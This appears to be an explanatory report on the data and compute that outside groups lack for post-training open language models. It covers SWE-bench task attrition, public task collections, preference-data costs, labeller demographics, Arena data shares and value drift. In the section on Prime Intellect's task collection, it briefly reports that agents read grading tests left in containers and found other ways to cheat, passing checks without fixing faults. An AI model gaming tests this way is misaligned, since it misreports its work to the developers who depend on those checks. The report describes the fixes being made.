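At the largest scale, outsiders need a wealthy backer. Marin's 535-billion-parameter run used computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). OpenThoughts-Agent used European and American public supercomputers. The start-up Arcee AI paid for its own 400-billion-parameter open-weight model, which cost about $20 million according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. A start-up can't often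 repeat that expense. So anyone can read these recipes, but the groups that can follow them from the first step depend on a few donors, governments and investors, who gain some influence over which models exist.

### The distance to the best closed models

Benchmark tables give only a rough idea of how far apart models are, partly because developers test them in different ways. In July 2026 Poolside (2026), a company that makes coding models, listed the open-weight model Inkling at 63.8 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while IFM listed it at 55.1. Differences of less than about 10 points in such tables may therefore mean little.

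K2 Horizon's largest model scored 70.2 percent on that benchmark in IFM's own table, compared with 80.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 80.5 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It beat Luna by 34.0 to 31.1 on a test of using tools in banking tasks, but trailed by 8.6 to 21.0 on a test of research-level physics. In Poolside's figures, its own open-weight model came within 4 points of Claude Sonnet 5 on one software benchmark but was 14 points behind on another, DeepSWE. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 9 percent on DeepSWE and Luna scored 67. Open models may look most competitive on the benchmarks that their developers know best.

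These tables also leave out the strongest closed models, which makes open models look more competitive than they are, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released better models since. K2 Horizon still looks months rather than years behind. However, outsiders couldn't have built it from what IFM had published at launch. It is evidence that a well-funded institute can get close to the leading companies, but not yet that others can do so using a published recipe.

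Models whose recipes really are public are further behind. OpenThoughts-Agent scored 26 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That isn't strictly comparable with scores of about 80 percent on version 2.1, but the change of version is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Snowball was probably one and a half to two years behind the best closed models when it came out, since it roughly matches a model family from August 2025, when OpenAI was already selling stronger closed models. Part of that gap is because Snowball is much smaller than the leading models. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model should be closer after post-training.

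## What do outsiders still lack when the recipe is public?

Outsiders with a public recipe still lack most of the tasks, human judgments and user feedback that go into a leading model, and they lack the computing power to use them. The shortage of tasks has eased in coding and web search, where public collections now hold hundreds of thousands. For office work and most professional fields, developers still have to make or buy tasks.

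### Documents and tasks

Pretraining needs vast amounts of text which, as Hall puts it, was "just kind of lying around". Volunteers had written Wikipedia, programmers had published code and scientists had posted papers, all for their own reasons. Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived web pages since 2007, holds around 10 petabytes that anyone can use. About 60 percent of GPT-3's training data came from it, and open models such as Marin's still depend on this kind of material.

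Post-training uses tasks, which people rarely leave behind in a reusable form. Suppose an adviser at the housing charity helps a tenant fight an eviction. The adviser reads the notice, asks about the tenancy agreement, phones the landlord, and changes the plan when the landlord backs down. Afterwards the charity may have a letter on file, but a model can't practise handling the case with only that letter. A reinforcement learning task would require someone to recreate the tenant's documents, simulate a landlord who answers the phone, and build a grader that can distinguish good advice from bad. Much of the information they would need was never recorded. Hall therefore compares making tasks to manufacturing, whereas preparing web text is closer to cleaning.

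Software is the main exception. Programmers keep old versions of their code, describe faults in public and write automatic tests. They can also package a program in a container with everything it needs to run. Open-source projects have therefore preserved most parts of a task without meaning to, but most of their records are unusable.

### From 90,000 code changes to about 400 tasks

Hall traces how many candidate tasks the developers of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repair tasks released in 2023, had to discard. They collected a little over 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 Python projects. They needed changes that the project had accepted, that addressed a reported issue and that altered a test, and only about one in eight qualified. For about 80 percent of those, the developers couldn't rebuild the program as it had been at the time, or it failed when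 they ran it.

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 experienced programmers to check a random 1,699 of the remaining 2,294 tasks. It kept 500 and released them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because the company's o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

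| Step | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find accepted changes with a reported issue and a test | about 90,000 | 11,407 | about 12.7% |
| Rebuild the program and run the tests | 11,407 | 2,294 | 20.1% |
| Human review of a random sample | 1,699 | 500 | 29.4% |
| Later audit of 138 tasks | 500 | 418 | 83.6% |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 0.6 percent, or one usable task for every 160 pull requests. At that rate, a group that wanted 10,000 such tasks would need about 1.6 million pull requests. It would also need a lot of skilled labour, since three programmers checked each task in OpenAI's first review, or about ten reviews for every task that survived. The true yield may be lower, because nobody audited the other 362 tasks, and some of them could have tests so lax that a wrong fix passes.

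Most of the faulty tasks had tests that were too strict. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail by choosing another name.

A test like that would also distort training. Suppose a model fixes the fault in all 16 attempts, but only four happen to use the expected name. DeepSeek's group scoring would give those four +1.73 and the other twelve −0.58, so the model would learn to guess names.

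Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Programmers write issue reports and tests for colleagues who can ask what they meant, so a task's description and its tests often don't match.

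But the second audit also suggests that checking tasks is starting to take less human work. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, while a separate review with five engineers per task found 249. An outsider could do the same, although it might miss some faults that people would catch.

### The growing public supply

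Prime Intellect, a start-up that sells computing services for AI training, has collected 23 public sets of tasks from universities and companies and made them work with the same software. According to its *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, the sets contain about 365,000 tasks. About 198,000 are in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 at the command line.

Nearly a quarter of the total comes from SWE-smith, which gets around the shortage of usable pull requests by putting bugs into working programs and keeping the tests that catch them. This avoids having to match old changes to old bug reports, but the artificial bugs may be unlike the ones people report.

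The total of 365,000 overstates how many tasks are ready to use. Prime Intellect automatically checked whether the tests in several of the sets failed on the unfixed code and passed once the original programmer's fix was in place. In R2E-Gym, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed both checks, but only 2,232 of 4,703 did in Multi-SWE and 6,275 of 32,079 in SWE-rebench-V2. The total still includes all 32,079. These checks also can't detect tests that are too strict, because the original fix always passes its own tests.

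Some of the original releases also let agents cheat. R2E-Gym left the grading tests inside the container, where an agent could read them and write code that passed without fixing the fault. Prime Intellect hides test files until the agent has finished, but agents in its own training runs have found other ways to cheat. It plans to move grading to a separate container.

The collection still saves a small group a lot of work. Prime Intellect supplies settings for training the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air on one of the software sets in two days with six servers. It also runs a public Environments Hub, and used tasks that outsiders contributed there to train its INTELLECT-3 model. OpenEnv, which Meta and Hugging Face launched in 2025, gives developers a common format for tasks and a place to share them.

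Three months after Prime Intellect published its collection, Feuer still wrote that very little high-quality reinforcement learning data was public. This is probably fair if high quality means human-checked tasks in many fields. The collection's 365,000 tasks cover only three kinds of work, and training variety seems to affect how much an agent can do. Fang, Cai and colleagues, in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, closely link the breadth of an agent's tool use to the diversity of its training environments.

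Software might generate some of the missing variety. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic method that produced 1,000 artificial settings based on everyday situations, with an average of 35 tools each. An agent can learn to look up a record or change a booking in such a setting, but it's less likely to learn what an experienced housing adviser knows unless the adviser helps to write the setting.

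### What is still only for sale

Much of the remaining variety comes from commercial suppliers. Scale AI's sales catalogue, *Frontier Training Data. Ready Today*, offers simulated businesses built with real company data, step-by-step recordings of professionals using office software, and freelance projects in fields such as animation and game development. Each task in one set takes between 50 and 100 tool uses. Scale AI licenses these ready-made sets and says it can deliver them within weeks.

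Another set in the catalogue trains agents to notice missing or conflicting information and ask about it before they act. This is a matter of behaviour as much as skill, since asking first might be annoying in a coding agent but essential in one that sends letters to a landlord. A developer that licenses the set also adopts Scale AI's view of when an agent should stop and ask.

Scale AI sells coding and command-line tasks too, even though free ones are plentiful. Its selling point is that it chooses tasks leading models still fail. Easy tasks stop being useful as a model improves. If a model solves a task 98 percent of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will succeed about 72 percent of the time (0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.72), and the model learns nothing from those groups. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. So public tasks may remain useful for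 small models long after they stop helping anyone catch up with the leading ones.

Working in public, as well as a lack of money, can make it hard for outsiders to buy tasks. Feuer reports that other new laboratories have bought closed datasets from brokers and hired large engineering teams to build private training software. Marin develops its models in public, so it could use a purchased dataset only if the seller allowed publication or if Marin agreed to keep part of its recipe secret.

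### Why preference data ages

Human comparisons can lose their value faster than tasks, because each one covers only two particular answers. Suppose an old public dataset compares replies to tenants from a model that often got notice periods wrong. A reward model trained on it will give high scores to replies with the right dates. A newer model always gets the dates right but sometimes buries its advice under warnings. No labeller compared replies on that point, so the reward model might give the clear reply 1.6 and the cluttered one 1.5. That gap implies only about a 52% chance that a labeller would prefer the clear reply (σ(0.1) ≈ 0.52), so training on these scores will do little to correct the new model's fault.

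Developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds, using answers from the latest version of their model. In a 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert counted five rounds for Meta's Llama 2 and six for Llama 3.1. Lambert also doubted that comparisons made for one model would be useful for another, and recalled an unsuccessful attempt at Hugging Face under a small paid contract.

One failed attempt is weak evidence, and Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. But the Tülu 3 results also suggest this need, since Ai2 did better when it kept published prompts and replaced the old answers and judgments. An outsider can do this cheaply if a language model does the judging, but new human judgments cost far more.

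### Six weeks with a data supplier

Even a small contract for human comparisons costs about $500,000 for six weeks, more than 30 times as much as the computing for the final runs of Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model. Lambert estimated in 2024, partly from rumours, that Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for Llama 3.1.

The schedule is also hard on newcomers. Lambert describes the first weeks as calibration, when the buyer and supplier refine what they want from labellers. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the deliveries still continue, and an inexperienced team may pay for comparisons between answers from a model it no longer trusts. Delaying is also difficult, because suppliers book their labellers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and coding. Lambert adds that some suppliers have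 delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

The default terms often forbid publication, so the next group has to pay for labelling again. But a buyer with enough money or prestige, such as a government or foundation, might be able to change those terms by insisting on publication before signing.

### How firm is the computing estimate?

SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training rose from 5 to 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing. This is hard to check because neither company publishes such a breakdown. The figures probably come from SemiAnalysis's commercial model, which estimates AI companies' revenue, profits and computing needs.

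Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27 percent of this went on serving paying customers, and at least 66 percent on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. This makes SemiAnalysis's total of 62 percent for pretraining and post-training in late 2026 plausible, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides training between the two. The research group Epoch AI calculates from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training, and half for serving users.

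The direction of the change is better supported than the exact figures. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. But the figures also come from SemiAnalysis, so this isn't an independent check.

The percentages also don't show how much the total has grown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power increased about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025. If the two companies' combined total grew by the same factor over SemiAnalysis's period, computing for pretraining would have risen by about 80 percent even though its share fell from 67 to 7 percent. Computing for post-training would have risen nearly 190-fold. This is only a rough illustration, because the periods differ and Epoch AI's figure covers one company.

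Long tasks explain much of the increase. In his November 2026 talk, Lambert showed figures from Microsoft AI for a million attempts during one day of training. The median attempt took 7 minutes in mathematics and science but 93 minutes in software engineering, with 249 turns. With 16 attempts per task, one software task would take about 25 hours of running time, although the attempts can run in parallel. Many tasks also need a language model to grade the attempts, which takes more computing.

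Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the level of leading models is quickly moving out of reach, much as pretraining did by early 2023. He thinks enough funding could solve this. A cheap recipe like Tülu 3 remains useful, but training on its short maths problems takes far less computing than training on the long tasks used for the latest agents.

### Feedback from users

User feedback is even harder to get, because a developer first needs users. Some of the best public evidence on its value comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, where visitors send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The developers of those models can collect the prompts and train on them.

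Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 41 fully open models together received 8.9 percent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 percent, 68 times the combined share of leading university and non-profit laboratories such as Ai2 and Stanford.

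Several of Arena's practices contributed to this gap. Arena showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, OpenAI's and Google's models each appeared in up to 34 percent of comparisons, while those of the small developer Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. Companies could also test unreleased models privately, and Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one private model to testing three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

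A company that hosts its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. A developer that relies on another company for hosting often has to use public data or request 20 percent of the data involving its model. Arena had publicly released about 100,000 comparisons with their prompts and another 1.9 million without them. Many small open developers can't afford to host their models for the public, which puts them at a disadvantage.

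To measure how much Arena data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model, with Arena data making up 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
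|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 percent in relative terms, while general knowledge declined slightly. Arena data seems to have taught the model to answer the sort of prompts that Arena's visitors write. Part of the gain may come from repeated prompts, since 7.3 percent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month.

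Arena disputed several of these findings. It said that open models made up 40.9 percent of its data, and that a figure of about 9 percent left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues count open-weight models separately, at 29.7 percent, and adding the fully open ones gives 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure. But Meta and Google make Llama and Gemma, so a large share for open-weight models doesn't mean that small outsiders get much of the data.

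Arena's operators also said that any developer could test as many models as it liked if there was capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. They showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. These explanations are reasonable, but large companies still end up with most of the data.

Their objection to the training experiment is stronger. The 112 percent gain was measured on a fixed set of 500 prompts, with a language model rather than Arena's visitors judging the answers. Singh and colleagues chose this test because its results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's rankings. That correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, so the experiment can't show how far such a model would rise in the real ranking. Several members of the team also worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena and had complained about how rarely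 its model appeared.

Arena collects little feedback compared with what large companies can collect from their own products. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI serves around a billion users. If one in 10,000 of them rated an answer each day, OpenAI would collect 100,000 ratings a day. Within three days it would pass the 250,000 votes that the French government's service gathered in 16 months. Outsiders can't match that volume, but they may not need to if they serve a narrower group. The housing charity could learn more from a few thousand tenants who reported whether its advice had helped, but it would first have to build something they wanted to use.

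## Whose judgments do the open human datasets contain?

The first open datasets of human judgments came from narrow groups, mainly American crowdworkers and volunteers who already followed AI. Later ones draw on thousands of people in dozens of countries. People in a broader group prefer different answers. It's less clear that training on their judgments gives a model different values, because labellers can only choose between the answers someone shows them.

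### Who the labellers were

Anthropic recruited labellers for its helpful and harmless dataset through two freelance sites, MTurk and Upwork, and limited the MTurk workers to people in the United States. Early on, Bai and colleagues noticed that about 20 people were producing about 80 percent of the data. They kept those who wrote the most varied and sophisticated conversations, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges, and later relied on a core group of about 30. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63 percent of the time, where chance agreement would be 50 percent. Of the 115 workers outside the core group who answered a survey, 94 described themselves as white.

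Anthropic mostly let these workers decide what "helpful" meant, but it also gave them a page of examples and advice. It told them that on important or sensitive questions, the assistant should be especially humble and encourage the user to seek expert advice. A worker who followed this guidance might well have preferred Answer B, which refers the tenant to an advice service. Anyone who trains a model on these comparisons also adopts some of that caution.

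The OpenAssistant project relied on volunteers instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people wrote both the prompts and the assistant's replies, then rated and ranked them. The website encouraged them with points and leaderboards, and a small number of enthusiasts did a large share of the work. In a survey announced on the project's chat server, 89 percent of respondents were men and the median age was 26. Only 270 people answered, and the most active volunteers were most likely to see the announcement, so the full group may have been more mixed. Spanish is the dataset's second most common language, largely because well-known Spanish-speaking machine learning figures publicised the project.

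A team led from the University of Oxford designed the PRISM dataset to show how judgments vary between people (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The team paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They matched their British and American samples to census data and set quotas for other regions. They deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and they linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. But all the participants spoke English, and they were still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

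Nvidia wanted consistent judgments that companies could use. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 American labellers hired through Scale AI. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 labellers, who needed a relevant degree for scientific questions and work experience for programming ones. Nvidia published its labelling guidelines with both datasets. These guidelines are more recent than the InstructGPT instructions but less well known.

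Meta's Community Alignment has the most comparisons of the six. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's 3,603 labellers, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt. Labellers explained 44 percent of their choices in writing.

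| Dataset | Who judged | Instructions | Size | Languages | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Mostly US crowdworkers, with a core group of about 30 | Choose the more helpful and honest reply or, in the harmlessness task, the more harmful one | About 169,000 comparisons | English | MIT licence |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | More than 13,500 volunteers | Detailed public guidelines | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | 35, but mostly English and Spanish | Apache 2.0 licence |
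| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | None on what makes a good answer | 68,371 rated answers | Almost all English | Free to download, but users must not try to identify participants |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 paid US labellers | Detailed public guidelines | 10,681 pairs of rated answers | English | CC-BY-4.0 licence |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | More than 6,400 paid labellers from 77 countries and regions | Detailed public guidelines | 40,476 comparisons | English and 13 others | CC-BY-4.0 licence |
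| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 paid labellers in five countries | Choose the best of four answers | 233,319 comparisons | English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi | Free to download |

Even when a dataset has many labellers, they may not have decided what it rewards. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that project managers and clients often choose which values take priority. Nvidia's guidelines, for example, told people judging code to consider whether it had enough comments, regardless of their own views on comments.

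### How preferences change with the people asked

PRISM is the best evidence that it matters who does the judging. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models with a method related to the one Google first used to rank web pages. In this method, an imaginary person moves at random between models and is more likely to move to a model that usually beats the current one. The models where this person would spend the most time rank highest.

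The ranking changed with the participants. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral's model of the same size ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since even random groups of 100 participants differed over which of the top ten models was best. Topics also varied by region, with Americans asking about abortion more often than people anywhere else.

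How well a model did also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, did well when people raised controversial subjects but not in everyday conversations, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, where visitors ask more about programming and practical tasks. PRISM's participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". But refusals, stock phrases and formatting together explained only 6 percent of the variation in scores.

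People also disagreed when they asked the same thing. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and their preferences still differed.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people from the American and British samples, found each group's favourite model, and measured how well it suited other people. Small groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. In the United States, all-male groups chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size.

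More surprisingly, groups of 100 white Americans chose models that suited the whole population slightly better, on average, than those chosen by representative groups of 100, but non-white people were worse off. A developer that looked only at the average would think the all-white group had done a good job. No model suited most people, either. Even the most popular one in the American sample won only 45 percent of the time when it appeared with three others.

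### How filtering hides disagreement

A developer that wants a consistent reward model has good reason to remove disagreement from its data. Nvidia asked at least three people to score each HelpSteer2 answer and added two more if the scores were far apart. It kept the three scores that agreed most and dropped the example if even those differed by more than two points on a five-point scale. In all, Nvidia and its supplier threw out about half of the judgments.

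Nvidia measured agreement between labellers with a version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. This version squares the gap between two scores, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. For helpfulness, agreement rose from 0.47 in the first batches to 0.71 after Nvidia clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable labellers, and to 0.79 after the final filtering.

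The same procedure can make a divided group look unanimous. HelpSteer3 uses a scale from −3, if the first answer is much better, to +3, if the second is. Suppose five labellers compare the two replies to the tenant. Three give −2 because they like the explanation of notice periods, and two give +2 because they think the tenant should see an adviser. The filter keeps the three scores that agree most, so the final label is −2 with perfect agreement. It discards the two +2 scores, even if they came from the best-informed labellers, the only ones who had ever faced eviction.

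When labellers disagree about a physics question or a faulty program, often one of them has made a mistake, so the filter is sensible. But the HelpSteer2 paper acknowledges that labellers can also disagree because of personal preference. A group that wants to train a model for a minority therefore needs data such as PRISM or Community Alignment, which keep each person's judgments separate.

### What answers people could choose from

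Labellers from diverse backgrounds can't express their different preferences if all the answers they choose from reflect similar values. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If a model writes four secular replies, labellers who prefer a religious one can't choose it.

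To see how often this happens, they compared the survey answers of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 models. The survey was separate from the Community Alignment dataset but covered the same five countries, with samples designed to represent each nation. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. The researchers had chosen three of these to represent opposite values and a middle position, and the fourth was a standard answer from a Llama model.

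The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to concern with self-expression. People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When the models answered the same prompts in English, they clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. Only 41 percent of people's scores fell within the area the models covered. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

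The survey probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person's score on a scale is based on about seven choices, so chance alone would spread the scores out. If people had picked at random among the three hand-chosen answers, about a third of them would have scored more than 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale. The main analysis also left out every choice of the standard Llama answer, so it ignored the cases where people were content with a model's usual answer.

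But another result doesn't depend on the survey. When the researchers had a model write four answers to the same prompt, on average 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included one focused on security. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether more varied answers would make it easier to teach a model particular values. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose the answer that best fitted a target value, such as tradition. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, training hardly moved two Llama models towards the target. With deliberately varied answers written by a single model, the fine-tuned models beat the original models about 70 to 90 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. Meta therefore used the same method for Community Alignment.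 For the opening prompt of each conversation, a model wrote three deliberately varied answers, which were shown alongside one standard answer.

### Does a different group of labellers produce a different model?

HelpSteer3 offers a partial test, because Nvidia used two suppliers. Scale AI's labellers judged the general, scientific and programming examples in English, and labellers from a company called Translated judged the examples in other languages. Nvidia trained one reward model on each part, then checked how often each could tell a right answer from a wrong one. With short answers, both picked the right one about 85 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was made longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 60 percent and the multilingual model's only to 78 percent.

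The assistants trained with the two reward models also differed. Wang and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B against each HelpSteer3 reward model. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with answers scored by a language model, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model and to 69.8 with the multilingual one. But the two parts of the dataset also differ in their languages, subjects and sources of prompts, so the labellers may not be the cause of the gap.

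A better test would have two groups judge the same answers, then train a copy of the same model on each group's judgments. Community Alignment would suit this well because many people judged the same prompts. But Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices in their training experiments, and Kirk and colleagues had groups choose between existing models instead of training new ones.

### Where a model's values come from

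In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined which stage of post-training changes a model's values. They took 550 questions from PRISM, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", with 50 on each of 11 topics. At many points during training, they had the model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92 percent of them.

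They measured the change in a stance as

M = v(after) − v(before),

where v is the average probability of that stance across all the answers on a topic. If the probability of a neutral answer goes from 0.30 to 0.68, M is 0.38.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and rapid effect. The team trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two open datasets, WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a language model. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of being neutral by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9 percent of training. Alpaca raised the same model's probability of being neutral by only 0.01, but its probability of being supportive by 0.15. These shifts came from the stances in the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral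 and 67 percent of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political views.

Preference training came next, on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data or on UltraFeedback, which contains GPT-4's judgments. The team tried three methods: PPO, which is reinforcement learning against a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that stops pushing once the chosen answer is ahead by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage changed values very little. On abortion, for example, the models' stances stayed broadly stable with either dataset. But their figures for UltraFeedback include some sizeable shifts towards support:

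| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A shift of 0.27 is hard to call minimal when Alpaca shifted values on immigration by 0.15. The results suggest that preference training usually changes values less than fine-tuning does, but can still change them.

Their explanation is a low "value gap", meaning that the chosen and rejected answers in both preference datasets usually take much the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Suppose that, in 90 of 100 pairs of answers about immigration, both answers take the same stance. In the other ten, one answer supports immigration and the other opposes it, and labellers choose the supportive answer six times. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that scored answers only by stance would score support ln(6/4),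 or about 0.41, above opposition, and it would have learned from only ten pairs. If the answers had differed in stance in all 100 pairs and labellers had chosen the supportive one 95 times, the difference would be ln(95/5), or about 2.94.

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalizes drifting from the fine-tuned model. With a smaller penalty, the model moved further. When they marked the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposing immigration. The same judgments can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on the training recipe.

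The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and the study didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Josh Engels and others report that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

A group that wants a model with different values seems more likely to get one by writing new example answers than by having new people judge existing pairs of answers. Relabelling can still work when the two answers follow different policies, as the replies to the tenant do. The housing charity could look for such pairs in the open datasets, but would probably have to write many of its own.

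### Who has trained on these datasets?

Even a perfectly representative dataset gives its labellers influence over models only if a developer uses it. The clearest evidence of use by a large company comes from Nvidia. While preparing HelpSteer2, it fine-tuned an in-house model with 22 billion parameters on OpenAssistant and Anthropic's data, then used that model to write the assistant's side of longer conversations. It also used HelpSteer2 to train a reward model from its largest base model, Nemotron-4 340B. Two other collections for training reward models, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, include HelpSteer2 data.

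OpenAssistant's organisers trained assistants from the Pythia, LLaMA and Falcon base models. Reinforcement learning didn't improve them as consistently as it had improved InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspected this was partly because their volunteers had ranked answers written by people, not by the model being trained. They recommended the finished models for academic research only.

The older judgments are becoming less useful. When Nvidia trained the same Llama 3 70B base model on different datasets, the resulting reward models scored 73.9 on a standard test with Anthropic's data, 79.1 with OpenAssistant and 88.8 with HelpSteer2. Prompts seem to stay useful for longer. Ai2 reused HelpSteer2's prompts in Tülu 3, and later datasets also include prompts from Anthropic's collection. The workers who wrote those prompts therefore still influence which subjects a model is trained on, but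 not which answers it learns to prefer.

For most other large developers, it's hard to tell. Meta said it used 10 million examples for Llama 3's fine-tuning and preference training, but gave few details about them. It presents Community Alignment as a resource for research. Kirk and colleagues hoped PRISM would be the kind of public good that Bai and colleagues had proposed, but they accept that their participants had no control over what developers would do with it. So far, researchers have used PRISM as a source of test questions for *Value Drifts* and for the experiments that led to Community Alignment. Its participants have therefore helped decide what researchers ask models about, even where no developer has trained on their ratings.

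## Do shared datasets make models more diverse or more alike?

Shared datasets probably make models somewhat more alike, but they don't seem to be the main reason models give similar answers. Developers reuse many of the same sources and often train on the judgments of a few leading models. But closed models resemble one another too, and some of the resemblance seems to begin in pretraining. Nobody appears to have measured how much shared alignment data adds to it. Open data also lets developers trace their sources and choose more varied ones.

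### GPT-4's judgments in an open dataset

*UltraFeedback* shows how an open dataset can spread a closed model's judgments. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the dataset to give open developers large-scale preference data without the cost of human labellers. They took 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, Google's Bard and several versions of Llama, answered each instruction. GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using written descriptions of what each score meant.

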